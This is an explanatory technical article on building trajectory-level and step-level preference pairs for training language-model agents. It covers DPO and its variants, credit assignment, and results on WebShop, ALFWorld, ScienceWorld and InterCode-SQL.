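# Trajectory-level and step-level preference pairs for training language-model agents

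## Agents, final rewards and preference training

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by acting in an outside environment, such as a website, a database or a simulated house, and reading the result of each action. One way to improve an agent is preference training, in which developers collect pairs of behaviours where one is better than the other, then adjust the model's weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A trajectory-level pair compares two complete attempts at the same task, while a step-level pair compares two alternative actions at the same point in an attempt. Most environments score only complete attempts, so developers can rank two attempts by their scores, but to rank two actions they have to estimate how much each contributed to the final score.

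### One episode, one score

An episode begins with a written instruction. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, which researchers call a thought, and then an action. The environment returns an observation, such as a page of search results or the contents of a drawer. The thought, action and observation together make up a step (or turn), and the full sequence of steps from the instruction to the end is the trajectory. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, the environment returns a single final reward, here always a number between 0 and 1.

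*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two runs of the same task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent is told to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. (The odd colour comes from WebShop's use of real product listings.) In both runs, the agent starts with the same thought and the same search, then clicks on the same product, a three-piece set of ginger hair cream at $15.99. In one run, it reasons that the product is already a three-piece set, ignores the options on the page and clicks "buy now", which scores 0.5. In the other, it clicks the option "3pcs" before buying and scores 1.0.

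The missing half comes from WebShop's scoring rule, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out in *WebShop*:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match is a factor in the reward that drops when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. If an instruction asks for one attribute, one option and a price limit, three points are available, so forgetting the option lowers the reward by a third. In the hair-treatment task, forgetting the option lowered the reward by half.

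The mistake in the three-step run was buying the product before selecting the option. The perfect run used the same search and the same click on the product, so neither of those actions was wrong. It also ended with "buy now", so the purchase was wrong only because the option was still unselected.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused the final reward. It is easy here because the runs are short and the worse one can be compared with a better one; the score of 0.5 alone would not be enough. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines an action's credit as the expected difference in final reward if one restores the situation just before the action, substitutes an alternative, and lets the episode play out under a fixed policy. (A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice the model with its current weights.) Buying at step 3 ends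 the episode with a certain reward of 0.5. Clicking "3pcs" yields 1.0 only if the agent then goes on to buy. Suppose it does so nine times in ten and otherwise runs out of turns and scores nothing. The click then has an expected reward of 0.9, and its advantage over buying at once is 0.4, rather than the 0.5 it would be if the agent always went on to buy. An action's credit therefore depends on the policy that plays the remaining steps.

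The easy alternative is to give every step the reward of the whole episode. Zhang points out that in a long episode, one wrong call at turn 3 then draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, note that successful trajectories also include detours and mistakes, and each of those steps would receive the full reward. According to Xiong and colleagues, most environments return only a final outcome, and Song and colleagues list among the limitations of their own work that current environments rarely show where an agent went wrong.

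### The four benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in experiments on preference pairs for agents, and their reward rules turn out to matter as much as their subjects.

WebShop holds 1.18 million products from amazon.com and about 12,000 instructions written by crowd workers. The agent can type a search or click a button, and it receives a reward only when it clicks "buy". Because the reward is graded, the average reward can differ widely from the success rate (the share of episodes with a perfect score). One agent from Song and colleagues averaged 63.1 out of 100 with a success rate of 33%, so its imperfect episodes still averaged about 45. Partial scores like the one for the hair treatment are common.

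ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of a simulated house. The agent has to find an object, often by opening drawers and cabinets, and put it in the right place. In most task types it must first heat, cool, wash or otherwise handle the object. In the experiments on preference pairs, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so an agent that heats the right potato but leaves it on the wrong counter gets the same score as one that never finds a potato.

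The tasks in ScienceWorld come from elementary-school science. In one, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes 30 tasks and roughly 200,000 possible combinations of action and object at each step, most of them meaningless. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals that add to the score, so the benchmark gives some information mid-episode, although Song and colleagues ranked their trajectories by the final score. Experimenters can also choose to discard partial credit, as in the training set-up in *State2State* (2026), which gives a reward of 1 for a perfect score and 0 for anything lower.

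In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries, reading the output, revising its queries and submitting a result. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *InterCode*, score an answer by dividing the number of records in both the returned and correct lists by the number in either. If the correct list has four records and the agent returns those four plus an extra one, it scores 0.8. Returning records in the wrong order also lowers the score.

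| Benchmark | Average length in turns | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4.9 | graded, 0 to 1 |
| InterCode-SQL | 5.3 | graded, 0 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | 10.1 | 0 or 1 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.4 | graded, 0 to 1 |

The InterCode-SQL figure comes from runs of GPT-3.5 by Yang and colleagues. The other three are averages over the expert trajectories of Song and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. All four figures are low compared with those in current agent work. Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

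### Supervised fine-tuning on expert runs

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers gather expert trajectories, meaning complete runs with a high reward, and train the model to reproduce them. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of systems that use some form of SFT. The sources of expert trajectories vary. For WebShop, Song and colleagues combined human runs with GPT-4 runs that had scored above 0.7, so an expert run may contain mistakes. For ScienceWorld, they took solutions from the simulator's search algorithms and had GPT-4 write the missing thoughts.

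The loss, as Xiong and colleagues write it, is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions:

SFT loss = − Σ log π(action at step t | everything before step t), averaged over expert trajectories

Here π is the model, and each action includes the thought before it. The sum leaves out the tokens of the instruction and the observations, because the agent does not produce them. (The corresponding equation in Song and colleagues has lost its logarithm, but their token-level version puts it back.)

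SFT produces most of the improvement in reward. Song and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, whose average reward was 17.9 on WebShop, 3.8 on ScienceWorld and 0 on ALFWorld. After SFT, it scored 63.1, 67.4 and 60.0 on tasks of types seen in training. GPT-4, prompted without extra training, scored 63.2, 64.8 and 42.9.

Yet the agent that bought the hair treatment without choosing an option had been trained with SFT, using only examples of good purchases. The SFT loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the expert's actions, but it has no term that specifically penalizes buying too early.

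### How DPO learns from a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a simpler way to train language models on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. In agent training, the final reward usually replaces these human judgements.

The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rank players in a tournament. Each item has a score r, and the probability that item w beats item l is

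P(w beats l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Final rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 give σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

Next comes the objective that reinforcement learning would use: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the agent at the start of this stage, normally the SFT agent. The constant β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the mathematics, this objective has an exact solution:

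π*(e) = π_ref(e) · exp(r(e)/β) / Z

The best policy π* takes the reference probability of each trajectory e and scales it up according to its reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, since it is a sum over every trajectory the agent could possibly produce. Solving for the reward gives

r(e) = β · log(π*(e)/π_ref(e)) + β · log Z

and now the trick appears. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the Z terms cancel. They cancel only if both items continue the same text, which is why the two trajectories in a pair must share an instruction and two alternative actions must share a history.

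What remains is a quantity called the margin:

m = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

It measures how much further the agent has moved toward the preferred item than toward the rejected one since training began. The DPO loss for one pair is

DPO loss = − log σ(β · m)

Training lowers this loss by raising the margin. DPO needs no separate reward model, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that it still learns an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's.

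The formula no longer contains the rewards. They only determine which item is w and which is l, so a pair with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 counts exactly as much as a pair with 1.0 and 0. If the two hair-treatment runs followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the worse one would win 38% of comparisons, and training on these mixed labels would settle where β · m = 0.5. In agent data, however, the run with the higher reward always wins, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin.

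What slows the process down is visible in the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the weights:

gradient of the loss = − β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

The bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred item and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−β · m), weights the pair in the update. When training starts, the agent equals the reference, so m = 0, σ(0) = ½, and every pair has a weight of β/2.

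In an invented example, the reference gives the preferred four-step run, with the option, a log-probability of −60 and the rejected three-step run, without it, −45. After some training, the agent gives them −56 and −51. The preferred run has gained 4 and the rejected run has lost 6, so the margin is 10. With β = 0.1, the value Song and colleagues used on WebShop, the weight is 0.1 · σ(−1) = 0.1 · 0.269, or about 0.027, a little over half its initial value of 0.05. A positive margin shows only that the agent has shifted toward the preferred run relative to the reference. Here the agent still gives the rejected run the higher log-probability (−51 against −56).

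Beta affects these weights in two ways. Song and colleagues set it to 0.5 on ALFWorld.

| Margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

A higher β gives a pair more weight at first, but that weight fades at a much smaller margin. At β = 0.5, a pair has almost no effect by a margin of 10, and in this sense a high β holds the agent close to the reference. The same table shows that a pair's weight goes up when the agent gets it wrong and the margin is negative. That is sensible if the label is right, but if the label is reversed, the update is strongest when the agent's ranking is correct.

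The gradient also shows how DPO assigns credit when it compares whole trajectories. In the hair-treatment pair, both runs begin with the same instruction and an identical first step, so that step's two contributions cancel and the search is not penalized. "Buy now" occurs in both runs but after different histories, so the update makes buying more probable after the agent has selected the option and less probable before. These effects are desirable. But the losing run's second thought, about the product's price, is also reasonable, though worded differently from the winning run's. DPO pushes its probability down with the same weight as the premature purchase. Over many pairs, some of this should average out because similar thoughts also appear in winning runs. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, describe trajectory-level pairs as a stable signal that obscures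 which steps deserve credit.

### Why researchers in 2024 chose offline pairs

The obvious alternative was online reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays episodes, updates its weights on the rewards, and plays new episodes with the updated weights throughout training. DPO on stored pairs is offline. The agent explores once, the developers build the pairs, and training then proceeds without the environment, though the developers may repeat this cycle a few times. Song and colleagues cited the instability of online training as a reason for working offline, as did Xiong and colleagues. Song and colleagues also cited its low efficiency. A year later, Gao and colleagues still objected to the computation and number of episodes it requires, and to the risk of exploring blindly among a vast number of possible actions.

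Song and colleagues trained their SFT agent further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard online algorithm. Its score rose from 63.1 to 64.2 on WebShop, but fell from 67.4 to 59.4 on ScienceWorld's familiar tasks and from 60.0 to 22.1 on ALFWorld's. Their own method, ETO, which applies DPO to pairs of failed and expert runs, scored 67.4, 73.8 and 68.6 respectively. Xiong and colleagues report the same PPO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld, but the two papers share authors and the figures match to the decimal, so they appear to come from one experiment.

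The comparison with PPO is also weaker evidence against online training than it seems. Xiong and colleagues tested a second version of PPO that received an estimated reward for every step instead of one reward at the end. It scored 65.7 on ALFWorld's familiar tasks, against 22.1 for ordinary PPO, and 60.2 on InterCode-SQL, against 57.2 for trajectory-level DPO. A good part of the apparent instability of reinforcement learning was probably the difficulty of learning ten-step behaviour from a single final reward of 0 or 1.

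The preference for offline pairs predates the rapid spread of online reinforcement learning for agents, which began in 2025. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses online reinforcement learning to train agents on WebShop and on ALFWorld, where PPO had failed badly two years earlier.

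## Building pairs from whole trajectories

The simplest way to build a pair is to match the agent's own attempt at a task with an expert's run of the same task. Song and colleagues built Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) on this idea, and later papers on trajectory-level pairs use ETO as their baseline. The environment only has to provide a score for each finished episode. However, DPO penalizes every step of the losing run, including the good ones.

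### The ETO procedure

1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories. Song and colleagues used three passes through the data and a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 1e-5.
2. Let the resulting agent attempt every training task once. There are 1,938 tasks for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld and 3,321 for ALFWorld, and they are the same tasks that the agent saw during fine-tuning.
3. For each task, compare the final reward of the attempt with that of the expert run. The run with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. If the rewards are equal, drop the pair.
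4. Freeze a copy of the current agent as the reference policy and train with DPO for three passes through the pairs. The learning rate is 1e-6, a tenth of the earlier value, and β is 0.1 for WebShop and ScienceWorld and 0.5 for ALFWorld.
5. Go back to stage 2 with the improved agent, collect new pairs and replace the reference policy.

In stage 3, the agent's run can be preferred over the expert's. This can happen on WebShop, where some expert runs are imperfect and the agent may make a perfect purchase. On ALFWorld, a pair exists only if exactly one of the two runs succeeded. The data set is small because each round yields at most one pair per task.

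The table below gives average rewards out of 100 for agents based on Llama-2-7B-Chat. "New" tasks are variations that do not occur in training. For example, an agent that has learned to boil water may have to boil lead. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) adds the agent's own successful runs to the expert set and repeats SFT, so the agent explores but never trains on its failures.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
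|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The comparison with RFT is the most informative because it suggests how much the failed trajectories contribute. On ScienceWorld's new tasks, RFT improved on SFT by 1.3 points and ETO improved on SFT by 12. Song and colleagues also let the SFT agent try each task ten times and kept its best score, but ETO scored higher on all five test sets.

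Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. ALFWorld has 134 new test tasks, so the rise from 67.2 to 72.4 amounts to seven extra successes, and Song and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. But ETO also improved other models on ScienceWorld's new tasks, raising Llama-2-13B from 57.6 to 68.6 and Mistral-7B from 52.2 to 62.5.

### Where the cycle stops working

Repeating the cycle raised scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld for two rounds, but they later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third rounds the agent was worse than the SFT agent it started from. The ETO results in the table therefore come from two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld.

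Song and colleagues blame overfitting. Every round uses the same tasks and the same expert runs, so the new pairs add little variety, and ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward makes the problem worse. As the agent improves, it also ties with the expert more often, and ties produce no pairs.

Replacing the reference policy may also contribute. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied a similar multi-round method for agents that solve math problems by running code. They point out that a fixed reference keeps the agent near its starting point, whereas a reference that changes every round limits only how far the agent moves in that round. ETO changes its reference every round, so β does not limit the total drift from the SFT agent. That is not a mistake in itself, since replacing the reference gave Xiong, Shi and colleagues better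 scores on tasks like those in training. But they had more fresh comparisons, and they associate a stronger tie to the starting point with less overfitting.

ETO also needs a competent agent to start with. Song and colleagues tried it on WebShop without any expert data. They let the untrained Llama-2-7B-Chat explore and ranked its runs against each other. The average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. RFT raised it from the same starting point to 48.4, and applying ETO after RFT raised it to 51.2.

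A likely reason is that a comparison between two poor runs shows which is less poor, but neither contains much to imitate. DPO also does not guarantee that the preferred run becomes more probable. The margin can grow while both runs become less probable, as long as the rejected run's probability falls faster. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang et al., 2026) discusses this problem in chat models, where the gradients of the two responses are often entangled because the responses share so much text.

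### One multiplier for every step

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors: the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. The environment's factors disappear from the ratio between agent and reference, because the same website or simulated house answers both. The margin is then a sum over steps:

m = Σ ρ(t) over the preferred run − Σ ρ(t) over the rejected run

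ρ(t) = log π(action t | history) − log π_ref(action t | history)

Xiong, Shi and colleagues show that the resulting loss is exact only if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise a run can win because of a lucky observation, and the loss credits the agent's actions for the luck. The problem does not arise in their math tasks, because code run twice after the same history normally prints the same output, but it would arise if the agent were talking to a human.

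The DPO gradient splits into steps in the same way. Its multiplier, β · σ(−β · m), depends on the margin m of the whole pair, so it is the same for every step.

Take the two hair-treatment runs again, with the same invented gain of 4 for the preferred run and loss of 6 for the rejected one. Divided among the steps, the changes in log-probability might be:

| Step | Preferred run | ρ(t) | Rejected run | ρ(t) |
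|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | 0 | search | 0 |
| 2 | open the product page | +1 | open the product page | −2 |
| 3 | select "3pcs" | +2 | buy | −4 |
| 4 | buy | +1 | | |

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is again about 0.027. It applies to all seven actions, and is positive for those in the preferred run and negative for those in the rejected run. The shared search cancels. Opening the product page almost cancels, but not completely, because the agent wrote a different thought before the click in each run.

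After the shared search, the rejected run consists of about a hundred words of reasoning and two clicks. The mistake takes up one sentence of seventeen words, where the agent decides that it can skip the options, and the purchase that follows. Everything else was sensible or harmless, including the decision to look at the right product, and DPO pushes it all down. The preferred run has a slip of its own: the agent remembers the price limit as $50 when the instruction said $40. With a product at $15.99 this did no damage, and the update makes the slip more probable. (The rejected run contains the same slip, so the two pushes partly offset each other.)

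The label on this pair is still correct, since it records only which run scored higher. It does not show how much each step contributed to the result.

How much does the blur matter? An equal multiplier does not mean an equal effect. Saini and colleagues note that the gradient of each token also depends on the preceding text and on weights that all tokens share, so a token that the model already predicts with near certainty barely moves. And Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, found a reason to think that DPO can work out some of the credit by itself. They treated text generation as a sequence of decisions and derived what each decision's log-ratio should be once training has reached the best possible policy:

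β · ρ(t) = reward at step t + value after step t − value before step t

The value of a situation is roughly the reward the agent can expect from then on, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference. Opening the right product page changes this value little, so its log-ratio should end up near zero in both winning and losing runs. The premature purchase lowers the value sharply, so its log-ratio should be strongly negative.

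The contributions of similar clicks average out once those clicks have appeared in many winning and losing runs. Until then they add noise to training, and ETO provides few pairs to average over. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyses this effect for online methods that give every step the same credit.

Conflicting signals are common. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price and put the first item in the cart. Clicking the sort button is correct, but a whole-run label marks it as wrong if the agent fails later and as right if it succeeds. After merging matching page states from different runs, Chen and colleagues found conflict rates of 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, and 27.0% on a set of 50 shopping tasks on Taobao. When they trained agents with KTO,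 a relative of DPO that uses single items marked good or bad instead of pairs, resolving the conflicts raised the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4% on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the Taobao tasks. DPO, unlike KTO, is partly protected from these conflicts because a step with an identical history in both runs cancels within the pair, but this only holds up to the first word where the runs differ.

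Longer runs leave more room for good steps before the first bad one. *Trial and Error*'s WebShop agent went wrong at step 3, but *InT* (2026) reports that more than 60% of first errors in failed attempts at reasoning problems came after the 50th step.

Song and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of ETO, that pairing a failed run with a complete expert run assumes the agent acted wrongly from the beginning. If an agent first goes wrong at step 3, the better comparison would be with an expert who takes over at step 3. Song and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might be able to find the bad step, though in their own simpler test, pairs of single actions did worse than pairs of whole trajectories.

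### DMPO: more weight for early steps

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also uses trajectory pairs, but its loss, called DMPO, gives early steps more weight than late ones.

"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" starts from the normalising constant Z, which cancels in ordinary DPO. The paper argues that in a task with several steps, Z depends on the situation at each step, so it cannot cancel between two runs that pass through different situations. The paper therefore applies the drift penalty to the whole distribution of situation-action combinations that the agent visits, rather than to the agent's choices in each situation. This requires only a single Z. The method also normalises each run's total for its length, so that a four-step run and a three-step run contribute the same amount of Z and it cancels.

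The premise is too strong. Earlier the same year, Rafailov and colleagues had shown that the values of the intermediate situations cancel in the sum, because each is added once and subtracted once. Only the value of the starting point remains, and since both runs share it, it cancels too, even if the runs have different lengths. Their proof is for deterministic text generation, and Xiong, Shi and colleagues reach the same result for agents in deterministic environments. Plain DPO on whole trajectories is therefore mathematically sound in such environments, and DMPO should be judged by its results as a weighting scheme.

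DMPO multiplies the log-ratio of each step by a factor φ. With steps numbered from 0 in a run of T steps, the derivation leads to

φ(t, T) = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

where γ, the discount factor, is a constant between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues print a slightly different formula, (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T), which is missing a factor of γ^t. It cannot be what they intended, because they state that only the first step counts when γ is 0, and in the printed version all steps then count equally.

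For the failed hair-treatment run, the weights are:

| Step | DPO | DMPO, γ = 0.99 | DMPO, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the product page | 1 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Buy without selecting the option | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

This weighting doesn't suit the example, since the only bad step gets the least weight. DMPO makes more sense for an agent that gets lost early and then rambles. Shi and colleagues found that their SFT agents often produced such runs, full of repeated actions or meaningless words. They tested the loss in a "noisy" setting that used these runs as the rejected trajectories, and in a "clean" setting that left them out. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, again out of 100 and averaged over three random seeds in the noisy setting.

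| Test set | DPO, noisy | DMPO, noisy | ETO, clean | DMPO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 60.1 | 61.9 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 57.6 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 47.4 | 43.3 | | |
| ALFWorld, new | 54.0 | 55.0 | | |

DMPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but often by a point or less, and it lost by four points on ALFWorld's familiar tasks. With Mistral-7B, the differences in the noisy setting ranged from −0.3 to +2.2. DMPO also has one more constant to tune than DPO, and Shi and colleagues tried ten values for it.

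Removing the junk runs helped more than changing the loss. It raised DMPO's score by 3.5 points on WebShop and by 10.5 on ScienceWorld's familiar tasks. On ALFWorld, agents trained with either loss scored far below the 60.0 and 67.2 that Song and colleagues reported for SFT alone. The two groups' SFT agents may have differed, but bad trajectory pairs seem able to do real harm even when every label is correct.

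The best evidence for the weighting comes from a separate experiment on ScienceWorld. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy pairs into three equal-sized groups by the length of the losing run and trained on each group. The agent trained with DPO performed worse as the losing runs got longer, while the DMPO agent's performance stayed fairly steady.

Their findings about γ are harder to interpret. Small values worked best with noisy pairs and large values with clean ones. Their explanation is that a small γ reduces the influence of noisy steps at the end of a run. This is true of the formula that follows from their derivation. In the printed formula, however, a small γ brings all the weights close to 1, which is almost plain DPO, so the explanation fails if the experiments used that version.

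### Weighting steps by the agent's confidence

A step's position in the run is a crude guide to where the mistake is. In *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the agent's confidence instead. They object that plain DPO treats every step of a failed run as bad, which makes many correct steps less likely. In one of their examples, the agent takes nine correct steps before an obviously wrong tenth. If that run lasted eleven steps, DMPO with γ close to 1 would give the tenth step less than a fifth of the first step's weight.

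The method, tlm-DRE for short, first asks how predictable each step was to the SFT agent. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the SFT agent assigns to the tokens in the step:

confidence = exp(average log-probability per token)

A step with a confidence above 0.9 gets a weight of 0.2, and any other step gets 1.0. Zhao and colleagues reason that after fine-tuning, low confidence mostly marks steps the model has not yet learned well. In the failed run they plot, confidence drops at steps 10 and 11, where the agent goes wrong. If the run has eleven steps and the other nine are above the threshold, the two uncertain steps carry 53% of the total weight (2.0 of 3.8), compared with 18% under equal weights.

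Zhao and colleagues also replace the DPO loss. Theirs comes from density ratio estimation, a family of methods for learning how much more probable one distribution makes an item than another does. Simplified, it is

loss = R(rejected run) − Σ c(t) · ρ(t) over the preferred run

where R is the exponential of the weighted sum of log-ratios, and c(t) is a fixed coefficient that depends on the step's weight and the reference probabilities. The second term works like a weighted form of SFT on the preferred run. The first pushes the rejected run down with a force proportional to R, which starts at 1. By the time the weighted sum has fallen to −3, R is about 0.05 and the push has nearly stopped. In DPO, by contrast, the push on the rejected run depends on the margin between both runs, so it can continue long after the rejected run has become improbable.

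Zhao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model than Llama-2:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| ETO (plain DPO) | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with step weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| New loss without step weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
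| New loss with step weights | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Adding step weights to DPO made a clear difference in only one column. On ScienceWorld's familiar tasks, plain DPO had made the agent worse than SFT, and the weights made up that drop and a little more. This fits the complaint that DPO pushes down correct steps. In the other columns the change was between −0.2 and +0.7, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding the weights to the new loss function helped in all four columns, but never by more than 0.8. Zhao and colleagues conclude in one place that the weights help more on new tasks and in another that they help more on familiar ones, which can easily happen with differences this small.

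The full method did better on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Plain DPO lowered the share of exactly correct answers from SFT's 27.8% to 26.4%, while tlm-DRE reached 33.8%. These agents used Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the loss. On ALFWorld, tlm-DRE scored 92.4 under the test conditions of GiGPO, an online method that scored 90.8, so training on stored trajectory pairs was still competitive there in 2026.

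The ALFWorld comparison with DMPO is of limited use. Zhao and colleagues list 70.0 for their method and 43.3 for DMPO with Llama-2-7B, but the DMPO score matches the one Shi and colleagues obtained with deliberately noisy pairs. On ScienceWorld, where the DMPO scores match Shi and colleagues' clean setting, DMPO is slightly ahead, scoring 72.4 to 71.4 on familiar tasks and 61.7 to 61.2 on new ones.

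Confidence is also only a proxy for correctness. An agent can be sure of a wrong step, which then gets a weight of 0.2 when it most needs correcting. The agent that bought the hair treatment, for example, showed no sign of doubt when it explained why it didn't need to look at the options. An unusual but excellent step in a failed run, meanwhile, is penalized at full weight. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking before training that confidence differs between preferred and rejected runs. They leave open whether the method can correct errors that a model makes with high confidence.

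## Building pairs from single actions, and how final rewards mislabel them

Comparing two actions at the same point confines the update to a single step, so it doesn't penalize good steps elsewhere in a losing run. Song and colleagues tested this approach on WebShop as a variant of ETO, described in an appendix. They labelled each action by the final reward of the run that contained it. Because that reward also depends on every later step, many of the labels are unfounded.

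### Replaying the expert and handing over

To build a pair for step t, the developers start a new episode of a training task and replay the first t − 1 actions of the expert's run, a technique known as teacher forcing. In WebShop this restores the expert's situation exactly since, as Xiong and colleagues point out, every action there has a deterministic effect. The agent then takes over. It chooses its own action at step t and plays on until the episode ends. (Researchers call this playing-on a rollout.) The result is two runs with a common beginning:

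expert's run: u, a(1), o(1), …, a(t−1), o(t−1), a(t), o(t), …, a(n), with final reward r

agent's run: u, a(1), o(1), …, a(t−1), o(t−1), â(t), ô(t), …, â(m), with final reward r̂

Here u is the instruction, each a is an action together with the thought before it, and each o is an observation. The hats mark what happened after the handover. If r is higher than r̂, the expert's action a(t) is preferred and the agent's action â(t) is rejected. If r̂ is higher, the roles swap. The later steps only produce the two rewards and do not appear in the pair.

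Building pairs from single actions yields far more comparisons than building them from whole trajectories. If the agent takes over from the expert at every step of every expert run, the 1,938 WebShop tasks, which average 4.9 turns, give about 9,500 comparisons instead of 1,938. The agent also has to explore more, playing roughly 15 steps (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) instead of 5 for a five-step task.

The two hair-treatment runs illustrate the labels. We treat the perfect run as the expert's and assume that wherever the agent takes over, it writes the same thoughts and makes the same choices as in its 0.5 run.

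| Agent takes over at | Expert's action | Agent's action | Agent's final reward | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | search | same search, same thought | 0.5 | expert better |
| Step 2 | open the product page | same click, different thought | 0.5 | expert better |
| Step 3 | select "3pcs" | buy | 0.5 | expert better |
| Step 4 | buy | buy | 1.0 | tie |

Only the label at step 3 is correct. At step 1, the two actions are identical text, so their gradients cancel and the false label has no effect. The label at step 2 is also false, but it does affect training. Both actions open the same page, yet the agent's is labeled worse because the agent missed the option at step 3.

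### One term from each sum

The loss for a step-level pair is

step loss = − log σ(β · [ρ(preferred action) − ρ(rejected action)])

where ρ is again an action's log-ratio between agent and reference, here after the instruction and the expert's first t − 1 steps. The trajectory loss adds up ρ over all the steps of each run, while the step loss keeps a single term from each sum.

A trajectory-level label only has to record which run scored higher. The loss on a step-level pair compares two actions, so the label has to identify the better action, but the scores are still for whole runs.

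Xiong and colleagues also switch from the expert to the agent partway through an expert run, but they include both continuations in the loss, from step t to the end of the episode. They call this a step-level pair, but it is a suffix pair. Training on it can still make sound steps less likely. However, the rejected text includes whatever lost the agent its reward, unlike the rejected text in the pair at step 2 above.

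Comparing single actions is sound in principle. Rafailov and colleagues' result on how DPO distributes credit implies that the log-ratios of two actions after the same history should end up differing in proportion to the difference in the actions' values. A good label therefore ranks the actions by the expected reward after each, with the same policy choosing the remaining actions in both cases. Zhang's definition of credit has the same requirement.

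### The expert's head start

ETO's step labels do not meet it. The expert's action gets the reward of the expert's later play, and the agent's action gets the reward of the agent's later play. Let Q(x) be the average final reward if the agent itself finishes the episode after action x. The gap between the two rewards then splits into three parts:

r − r̂ = [Q(a) − Q(â)] + [r − Q(a)] + [Q(â) − r̂]

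The first bracket is the real difference between the actions. The second is the extra reward from having an expert play the remaining steps. The third is luck, since a single rollout can turn out better or worse than the average.

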